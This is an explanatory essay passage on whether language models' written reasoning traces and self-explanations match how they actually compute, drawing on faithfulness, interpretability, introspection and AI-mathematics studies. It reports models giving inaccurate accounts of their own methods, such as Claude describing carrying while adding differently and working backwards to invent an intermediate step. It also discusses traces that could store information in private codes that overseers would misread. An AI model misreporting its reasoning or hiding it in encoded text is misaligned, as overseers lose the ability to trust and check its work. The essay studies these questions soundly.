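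We can test whether a model uses a written number in its ordinary sense by changing the number. If we change 120 to 130 in the tournament sum, a model that continues from the written total will answer 137. Anthropic's 2023 study *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a similar test that adds mistakes to traces. Models relied heavily on the trace in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

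When Scalena and colleagues altered half the numbers in shortened traces, most of the answers changed. The model may have calculated its answers from the altered numbers, or the damaged trace may simply have disrupted its computation. Checking how often the new answers match those implied by the altered numbers would help separate these explanations.

The words around the numbers seem to matter less. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the traces on tasks such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, and performance changed little. Storing each intermediate number in a single special token, which a reader couldn't interpret, worked even better for multiplication but worse on a task with larger numbers. For such tasks, the text seems to serve mainly to store intermediate results.

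Pan and colleagues describe components of the network that look up the result of the previous written step to produce the next one, and neurons that hold partial results such as carried digits. They also report that a model could keep track internally of its place in a problem even when written steps were missing or incorrect. This suggests that the network doesn't always depend on each line of the text.

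### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that a trace is best understood as storage. They compare the model to a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board must hold whatever the person needs next, but it needn't show the mental work behind each word. The person may also use private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

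Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which come up in many counting problems and start 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it. For 42 the calculation is

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

If the program prints each number and reads the list back in, the list is essential to the calculation. But the list doesn't show the multiplications or explain why they give the right answer. The program could also work out two numbers at a time and print only the second, leaving 1, 5 and 42. Or it could add 10 to every number before printing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The program would still work, but the list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who didn't know about the added 10.

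Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise store something other than a decision to reconsider. The example shows that this is possible, but not that models do it. Levy and colleagues leave that question open, but note that models might not, because learning from vast amounts of human text may favour storing information in the words' usual sense, and a private code would take extra computation.

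We can still learn something about a program's method from its stored results, though much less than from an explanation. For example, Catalan numbers also have a direct formula, which gives 42 as 252/6 without using any earlier Catalan numbers. If changing the 14 in the stored list changes the final 42, the program wasn't relying on that formula alone.

### Do models reason as a human would?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating traces as thought. They accept that some passages may look like sound human reasoning, but think the resemblance may be accidental, because models imitate how people write out solutions. Readers therefore can't rely on the resemblance when deciding whether to trust an answer. In one of the group's studies, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. In another, models learned more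 from R1's long traces than from traces that people found easier to follow.

They also object to reading much into the word "aha". When a person says it, something has just changed in their mind. A language model, they argue, has no such internal state, and its next round of computation differs only in having one more token as input. They are right that the word alone doesn't prove that anything changed inside the model, but the computation that precedes "aha" may include detecting a mistake.

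In the Quanta Magazine essay, Kambhampati hypothesizes that models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. On this view, the trace adds text to the prompt that makes a good answer easier to retrieve, much as people mumble to jog their memory. This fits the experiments with dots and swapped traces, but it fits less well with problems that need long chains of steps that depend on earlier results, where the text has to carry specific information.

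An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry in 2026, and the company released a summary of its chain of thought that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck describes this release as the chain of thought itself when he defends the view that the model reasons as a human would. He also dismisses earlier critical results from Apple as the product of a training quirk that he says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. Apple's results were about models that failed on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty, so if newer models solve those puzzles, that shows they are more capable, not that their traces match their computation.

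Much of the evidence that written reasoning doesn't match the computation inside the model comes from small or old models. The maze models had about 380 million parameters, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after training an existing model with 8 billion. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. The tests from 2026 cover larger and newer open models, but not GPT-5.5 or its successors, whose raw traces OpenAI withholds. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest models.

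Newer models may more often acknowledge what influenced them, but they may also be better at working without writing anything down. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B. However, recent large models gain from filler tokens, while Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not.

### When the idea comes before the sentence

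A step labelled as an insight may record something the network computed earlier. For example, when asked for the capital of the country where the Ajay River flows, a model can answer New Delhi without writing "India". Pan and colleagues describe experiments on questions of this kind in which early layers identified the unstated intermediate fact and later layers used it. In other cases, the network went directly from the question to a memorised answer. If the model then writes "the river is in India", it may have already found the answer without that sentence.

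The same could happen with "every game removes one player". The network produces the first words of that sentence before the full idea appears in the text, so at least part of the idea may already be present in the network. The label marks where the idea appears in the text, which may be later than when it began to influence the model. Pan and colleagues also describe evidence that a network can follow the written steps and work toward a direct answer at the same time, with the two routes combining in later layers. The written reasoning might then describe only one of these routes.

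Researchers have started to look for differences in how the network processes different kinds of step. In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each step, they measured how much the relationships between its tokens changed from layer to layer, and called the total "reasoning energy". In one model's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, the steps that set up the problem had fairly high energy and the concluding steps had the lowest. In the other two models, on other tasks, the concluding steps often had the highest energy.

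Concluding steps also tended to have lower energy in wrong solutions. But Wei and colleagues grouped the steps by the network's activations and only then interpreted the groups by reading examples, so their results don't show that labels based on the text would reveal the same differences.

The depth argument suggests that some labels are more reliable than others. An insight such as the one about losers takes only one or two inferences, which a network could make without writing anything, so it may not have happened where it appears in the trace. A long calculation in which every result depends on the last is more likely to need the text, so its written intermediate results are more likely to be part of how the model reached its answer.

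A search is harder to locate, because checking many candidates in parallel doesn't need a long chain of steps. The model that Pfau and colleagues trained with dots could solve its task with a small brute-force search through every pair of codes, but a labeller would find no search in its output.

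## Can a model report how it solved a problem?

One could ask the model how it found the answer instead of resampling a trace or studying activations. Psychologists have long asked people this question, and they distinguish thinking aloud, in which people say what is on their minds while they work, from retrospective reports, in which people explain afterwards what they did.

A trace is closest to thinking aloud, because the model writes it before the answer. But a model may need to write down intermediate results that a person could usually remember without saying them.

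A model's reply to "how did you do that?" is a retrospective report. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) points out that this question simply triggers another round of text generation. The reply could still be true. While writing it, the network can use the earlier text and the activations it computed for that text, so the reply could draw on information about how the model reached the answer. It could also be a guess that any reader of the conversation might make.

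### How people explain their own solutions

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together the ends of two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most found the easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. Maier then asked them for another way. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other.

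After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When Maier asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the moving cord.

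Some of the people who mentioned the swinging cord may have been guessing. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord was a useless hint, and he showed it to some people before giving them the useful hint, the swinging cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the useful one had.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in their own studies. They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

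Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from what seems plausible, rather than observing them. In one of their experiments, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' reports were no better than those students' guesses. On this account, people can also be right about a cause without having observed it, if the real cause happens to be plausible.

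Some of the errors have other explanations. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them in the middle of a thought.

### What people can report while they work

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argue that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 can report the intermediate product 315 and the carried 3. Someone who adds 3 and 4 has no such steps to report, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. People also can't report steps that have become automatic with practice.

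Ericsson and Simon expect people to report their thinking accurately only if they speak during the task or immediately after it, recall a particular attempt instead of describing how they usually do such tasks, and say what came to mind without giving reasons for it. Asking for reasons can change how people do the task as well as what they report. In one study, teenagers who had to say aloud how figures were alike or different scored higher on a reasoning test, but took longer, than those who did so silently.

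When the conditions hold, reports can match behaviour closely. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people said where they would put each card, then put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

By contrast, in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked people for information they had never had. In one, an experimenter asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. The participants had not compared themselves with anyone during the experiment, so they had no memory of a reason.

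Ericsson and Simon also point out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described the solution as having several steps mentioned the hint. Those who left out the hint described the solution as coming in a single step, so they may have attended to the hint too briefly to remember it. This could explain the omissions, but people who credited the twirling weight seem to have inferred a cause. Ericsson and Simon accept that people make such inferences when they lack the memory they need.

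In later tests, retrospective reports showed substantial forgetting or invention on every task studied. The researchers concluded that verbal reports need to be checked case by case because no theory can guarantee their accuracy.

These conditions depend on how human memory works, but language models may have a comparable limit. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses work by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for internal representations that the model can put into words and found a set of them in a band of intermediate layers. If a model can report only what enters this set, it may be unable to describe the rest of its computation, just as people can't describe how they remember that 3 + 4 = 7.

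### Adding one way and explaining another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known mismatch between a model's method and its explanation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The researchers found that the network used a different method. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. Another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

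To find these pathways, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The original neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The substitute imitates their combined output using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it. For the addition features, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for patterns in which sums activated each feature. They then traced which features had influenced the answer, removed the minor ones and grouped the rest.

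The result describes the substitute, so the researchers also tested features in the original network. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of publication, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The last digit changed from 5 to 8, as it should for 9 + 9, so the feature does help the model add.

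The method can miss a great deal. It doesn't explain the network's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and it leaves errors where the substitute fails to match the original. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The evidence for the two pathways is good, but the model could also have used a carrying procedure that the method missed.

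The model's explanation is also partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9. But in the pathways the researchers found, this step determines only the last digit, and the network doesn't carry a 1 to the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned them differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people describe the method they learned at school, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation predicted the right digits. Ordinary training never compares the explanation with the method, so a model can become good at explaining and adding even if its explanation doesn't match its method.

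The same problem can affect a trace, even though the model writes it before the answer. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model worked backwards from a target answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects to judging explanations by whether they trace a mechanism. People explain an answer by giving reasons that make sense in the subject, not by describing their neurons, and a model can do the same. Carrying the 1 is a sound reason why the answer is 95. But the model's explanation also presented carrying as the method it had used, and people who add by carrying can report the carried digit without knowing anything about neurons.

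### Planting a concept in the network

Researchers rarely know what a network did, so they have trouble checking its reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that a true report and a merely plausible one therefore get the same score, and that a model that always claims to notice something does as well as one that really notices. Researchers can solve this by changing something inside the network and then asking the model about it.

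Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this approach and counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report would change if the internal state changed.
- Internality: the model doesn't get the information by reading its own output.
- Metacognitive representation: the network registers a fact about its own state before the model puts it into words.

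A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual type of language model, meets the first condition but may fail the second, because it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

Lindsey injected the concepts by steering. To get the pattern for "ocean", he compared the activations after the request "Tell me about ocean" with the average for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, and the injection was active while the model answered. A judge model counted a success only if the model replied coherently, identified the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

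At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result.

In most trials, however, the model failed. With "ocean" injected, it once denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

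Detecting a change may also be easier than identifying it. In 100 trials with strong random patterns, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought 9 times, but the words it named had no discernible connection to the patterns. Lederman and Mahowald also found that models detect injections, and they describe this form of introspection as "content-agnostic".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model about its earlier work. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model answered that the word was intentional. The later answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the text, so a model's report on its earlier work can use information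 that a reader of the text doesn't have. The report can also be wrong, as it was here, since Lindsey had inserted the word.

Researchers have begun to find the components that affect a model's reports about its hidden states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed these states while keeping the visible text the same. It found some components that influence whether the model reports a change and others that influence where in the text the model locates it.

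Models do not report every state that affects them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern of activations associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it in the activations where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control tests, except in one comparison where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

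So some models can sometimes report something about their internal states. But Lindsey kept the planted concept active throughout the reply, whereas a model explaining how it solved a problem would have to report a series of short-lived computations that had ended before it was asked. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, since the most capable models Lindsey tested generally did best.

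### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Another approach is to compare a model's reports about itself with what an outsider could work out. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted it better than other models did, which suggests that they had information an outsider lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with work by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's answers matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than other models' answers did, which suggests that the models couldn't examine their own knowledge of language.

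*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. This resembles the result with the novel, where readers and non-readers gave nearly the same account. The researchers also tested whether pressure to give acceptable answers was keeping models from reporting self-knowledge, but removing that pressure did not restore what was missing. Models still did worse than expected even when shown the exact question used to measure their behaviour.

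In the blog post *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), four leading models named the octopus as their favourite animal in 37 of 40 conversations, but they inaccurately described how they would answer if the questions came in a different order. Ericsson and Simon would not expect people to do this well either, because people can't remember a situation that hasn't happened.

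Models do better at judging what they know. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* found that recent models can assess their confidence in their knowledge and use it to make decisions. The results differed between factual questions and ones that require reasoning. But a model can judge that it is likely to be right without knowing how it got the answer.

Training can also teach models about their own decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to make decisions in new ways, then asked them to describe how they decided. For example, one could train a model on choices that give price twice the weight of size, without stating the weights, and then ask it how much each factor matters. The models gave accurate, quantitative descriptions.

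This is better evidence than the usual explanation of a choice, because the researchers knew which process they had trained. But *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) relays a concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Training might teach a model both to favour price and to describe itself as favouring price. If researchers changed the weights inside the network, the description might stay the same. Training a model to give better reports could make this problem worse if it rewards only accuracy.

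### Reports of insight and search

When a model says it solved the tournament puzzle by noticing that every game removes one player, it may only be repeating a standard explanation, as it may when it says it added two numbers by carrying. Nisbett and Wilson's account suggests that people might also credit that idea because it is the most plausible source of the solution.

A model can report trial and error accurately if the failed attempts are in its trace and the trace is still part of its input. But it could do so by rereading the text, as any other reader could, so the report wouldn't be introspective by Lindsey's standard. If the search happened only in the activations, as in the model that Pfau and colleagues trained to use dots, the model would have to detect the search internally to report it. It can't report attempts from separate runs, because nothing from those runs enters its input.

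People's accounts of insight can also leave out the search that led to it. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1937 study in which Durkin had people think aloud while they solved block puzzles. Some reported sudden insights, but the recordings always contained earlier steps that had led to the idea. Researchers could similarly compare a model's later explanation with its trace.

Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's rule that a record of someone thinking aloud is relatively reliable for what it contains, but not for what it omits. A model's retrospective report may be unreliable even for what it contains. The reply about 36 + 59 left out the estimate of the sum's size and included a carried 1 that the researchers couldn't find.

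### Did the model reason, recall or guess?

Searches found no study that asks a model whether it reasoned, recalled or guessed and then checks the reply against an independent measure. The closest may be *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which a model completes pairs of words, either with a word it is given or with one it makes up, and later has to say which source each word came from. The researchers know the right answer, but the source of a word is much simpler than how a model solved a problem.

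Researchers can measure how a model solved a problem without asking it. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) estimates the shares of reasoning, memorisation and guessing from how a model's accuracy varies when the answer options change position. Researchers can also check the model's activations for an unstated intermediate fact, whose presence Pan and colleagues describe as a sign that the model didn't take a shortcut.

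Researchers can also change the intermediate fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin. After they replaced the network's representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin in the same network, so the correct answer to whether a model reasoned or recalled may sometimes be that it did both.

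Researchers could combine these methods by inventing 200 two-step questions about fictional towns and teaching the separate facts to two copies of a model. One copy would also learn the final answers to the first 100 questions, and the other would learn the answers to the remaining 100. Both copies would then answer every question in one word and say whether they had recalled the answer or worked it out. To check these reports, the researchers would replace the intermediate fact in the network. If the answer changed to match the new fact, the model had worked it out.

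If both copies gave the same correct answer, a reader of the conversation could not tell which one had memorised it. Neither copy could do well by always giving the same reply, because each had memorised only half the answers. Over 400 replies, guessing would give 50 per cent correct with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so 60 per cent would be well above chance. To include guessing, the researchers could withhold a fact from one copy and offer it four answers, so that it would still be right about a quarter of the time.

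A copy might still report that it recalled an answer only because the question seemed familiar. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar names, and changing such features made the model act as if it had information it lacked. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, both copies should be trained on all the questions equally often, with answers included for only half of them. The researchers could then block recall of the memorised answers to some questions, so that the model had to work them out. If the model's report depends on the method it used, the report should change from "recalled" to "worked out".

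## How much of the search is missing from a published trace or proof?

Even an accurate self-report covers only the run in which a model found its solution. Some of the search may have happened elsewhere, and neither the trace nor the write-up will then contain it. It could have happened in any of these places:

- Training: the model may have tried many approaches to similar problems and become more likely to use the ones that worked.
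- Parallel attempts: a system may run the model hundreds of times and keep one result.
- Code: the model may write a program that goes through a million cases, then copy only the outcome into its trace.
- Discarded drafts: people or models may rewrite a proof several times before anyone else reads it.
- Choice of problems: a company may try hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones its model solved.

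### Finding a rare idea by repetition

Suppose a model has a probability p of finding a particular route to the solution in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model finds a route once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of finding that route at least once is about 1 per cent in 10 independent attempts, 10 per cent in 100, 63 per cent in 1,000 and 95 per cent in 3,000.

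A successful trace looks the same no matter how many other attempts failed. In the tournament puzzle, the one trace in 1,000 that mentions the losers may begin with "every game removes one player". A reader who sees only that trace will think the idea came immediately.

Repeating an attempt helps only if someone can pick out a successful one. Mathematics suits this approach because computers can check many results. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the compiler accepts a finished proof only if every step follows from the previous ones.

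The formula also needs p to be the success rate on each problem, rather than the average across problems. If a model has a 1 per cent chance per attempt on ten problems in a list of 100 and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is one in 1,000. Using that average, the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts at every problem would solve about 63 per cent of the list, but they would actually solve about 10 per cent.

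### Search that happened in training

Reinforcement learning is also a search. R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs for each training question. Suppose a useful idea appears in one output in 1,000. Over 1,000 questions where the idea would help, the model writes 16,000 outputs, and about 16 of them contain it. If those outputs score well, the idea appears more often in later batches. By the end of training, the model may begin half its traces with it. Those traces don't show the failed attempts from earlier in training.

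Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more likely to appear. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave models from before and after this training many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly makes models more likely to produce correct traces that the original models could already write.

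Wen and colleagues replied later that year that a model with enough attempts can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be correct too, the trained models stayed ahead of the original models. Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

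Repeated attempts can't fully settle whether a model could solve a problem before training, because a model that would find a solution once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail 1,000 times in a row. If training raises its chance to one in two, it seems misleading to say that the model could already solve the problem. In either case, a trace from the trained model leaves out the search during training that made the solution likely.

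### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and nine in a square grid give 12. Larger grids can have more pairs per point if the unit is longer than the distance between neighbours. For example, moving 8 steps across and 1 up covers the same distance, √65, as moving 7 across and 4 up. In all directions, a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, but only four at distance 1. If we shrink the grid so that this longer distance becomes one unit, we get about eight pairs per point instead of two.

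With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement of points.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction generalises the grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger and larger number systems called number fields. The new points form a grid in many dimensions, which the construction flattens onto the plane.

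Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the result. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a simplified proof and their comments. One of them, Arul Shankar, reports that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to construct a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and then worked methodically towards the proof.

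This sounds like trial and error followed by an insight, but Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model wrote hundreds of pages and that outside experts saw only an edited version of its train of thought. OpenAI calls the published version "abridged", while Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* describes it as a rewritten summary. The difference matters because an abridged trace could still consist of the model's own sentences. OpenAI's Bubeck treats this release as the chain of thought itself, but the experts who rewrote it produced only an account of the trace.

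According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof's mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to improve the explanation. "One shot" describes only how the model produced this proof, so we can't tell from it whether other runs failed.

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many attempts came before the proof. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't say how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. It later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, which helps to estimate p for this problem but not for the others. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted by Smithsonian magazine, complains that the company disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources.

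### What labels on a summary can show

A rewritten summary can support labels about content. If the summary or the proof contains the idea of using larger and larger number fields, mathematicians can judge whether that idea makes the problem easier. A failed approach described in the summary is also reasonable evidence that the model tried it, assuming the editors were careful, but the summary may leave out others.

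Counts are much less reliable. Suppose a raw trace has 2,000 steps, five of which contain important ideas. If an editor keeps those five and condenses the rest into 45, the share of steps with important ideas rises from 0.25 to 10 per cent. Editing can also change the apparent pace. Shankar's impression that the model moved quickly between ideas might be right, but each short passage might instead condense twenty pages of failed calculation.

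Labels such as backtracking depend even more on the original wording, because schemes like ReasonOps rely on openings such as "wait", which an editor may remove. Researchers also can't measure a step's effect on the answer from a summary. They would have to start rollouts from the original text with the original model, and only OpenAI has both.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is another kind of partial record. It combines a timeline of an eleven-day project with verbatim excerpts from the reasoning of the company's model Claude. The excerpts are better evidence of what Claude wrote, but Anthropic chose them, so the share of insights among them wouldn't show how common insights were in the whole run.

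Anthropic published an annotated record of an agent working on a mathematics problem. It leaves out the model's private reasoning and gives only the length of each silent interval. The agent kept notes and draft proofs in files, so a reader can follow some of its work but can't label the private reasoning between the visible steps.

### How many attempts fail?

A few projects have reported their failures as well as their successes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 353 open Erdős problems that already had statements in Lean. In each episode, a language model edits a partial proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. Other models compare and rank the unfinished proofs, and later episodes build on the promising ones. The researchers stopped after 3,000 episodes if the system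 had found no proof.

The system solved nine of the 353 problems, or 2.5 per cent. Each problem could receive thousands of episodes, so this isn't the chance of success in one attempt. The researchers put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but they say this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve. If each of the 353 problems had cost $300, the cost per solution would have been about $11,800.

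Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave a simpler system 100 attempts at each of the nine problems. It solved each at least once, though at a higher cost on the hardest. To estimate the effect of parallel attempts, they divided the 100 attempts into groups and counted a group as successful if any attempt in it worked. Larger groups succeeded more often, with diminishing returns, as the formula predicts. For example, if one attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, groups of three, six and ten succeed about 49, 74 and 89 per cent of the time. The measured success rates can't be applied to other open problems, because the researchers already knew that a similar system could solve these nine.

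Success rates were also low elsewhere. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes an earlier DeepMind-led project that tried 700 problems, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In early 2026, The Decoder reported that a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on easier problems. In the same article, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that failures rarely get published, while successes spread widely.

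Newer models solve more of these problems, so the rates are probably out of date. Counting failures is still necessary, because a higher success rate doesn't show how many attempts came before a particular proof.

### Eleven attempts at one problem

*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* covers eleven runs on a problem that Naskręcki, the paper's author, wrote for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. The answer is a large whole number, and the official solution has seven key steps. Each run started from scratch and used at least about 100,000 reasoning tokens.

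Only one of the eleven runs got the right answer. Naskręcki gave each run one point for every key step it found and half a point for every step it partly found. The successful run scored seven, while the other ten averaged 2.2. All eleven found at least part of the first two steps. Only the successful run found all of the last step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the calculation, and one other run found part of it.

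Someone who labelled only the successful trace would find all seven ideas and might conclude that the model understood the whole problem. The other ten traces show that the model usually missed the last idea. In the successful run, the model also submitted a program instead of deriving the number, and called its result "our best guess".

If the true chance of success is one in eleven, a batch of eleven runs has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one correct answer. But one success in eleven runs gives only a rough estimate of that chance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 41 per cent.

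The runs also made similar mistakes. Three of them estimated the answer from smaller cases, and all three estimates were 6.4 to 6.8 per cent too high. Taking the average or the most common kind of estimate would not have removed this shared error.

Some of the search happened in code. Every run began with brute-force experiments on small cases, and six runs ended by submitting a program. Naskręcki reports an average score of 3.4 for these six, but that figure leaves out the one that succeeded. The average for all six is 4.0, compared with 1.0 for the other five runs. This doesn't show that writing code raised the scores, because a model may write a full program only after it has worked out more of the solution.

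### What a finished proof leaves out

A finished proof leaves out failed steps even when they all occurred in a single run. In one of Tsoukalas and colleagues' examples, the problem was whether certain sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers. The model reduced this to a few smaller claims and passed them to a separate proving program, which failed on the main one after ten minutes. The model concluded that this claim was too large to prove at once and split it into parts, all of which the program then proved in under three minutes. The final proof contains those parts but not the failed attempt that led to them.

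A published proof can be several drafts away from the discovery. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto announced on 4 January a proof by Aristotle, an AI system for formal mathematics. Two days later, Aristotle produced another proof from a new GPT-5.2 Pro response. Boris Alexeev then used Aristotle to simplify that proof, and the written explanation follows the simplified version. Labels on that explanation would describe the simplified proof and might reveal little about how the first one was found.

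OpenAI gave more detail about its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network of points joined by lines has a set of loops that together use each line exactly twice, unless removing a single line would split part of the network in two. For a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces form such a set.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI released the prompt as well as the proof. In the prompt, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to divide the work among up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. Sixty-four agents working for eight hours each would do 512 hours of work. The published proof is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. Readers can tell from the prompt that the search could have been large, but not how many approaches the agents tried or how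 many earlier prompts had failed.

The finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis is itself enormous. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof found with Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the accompanying paper has four pages and the Lean proof about 17 million lines. Claude's attempts at a human-readable version came to more than 250,000 pages.

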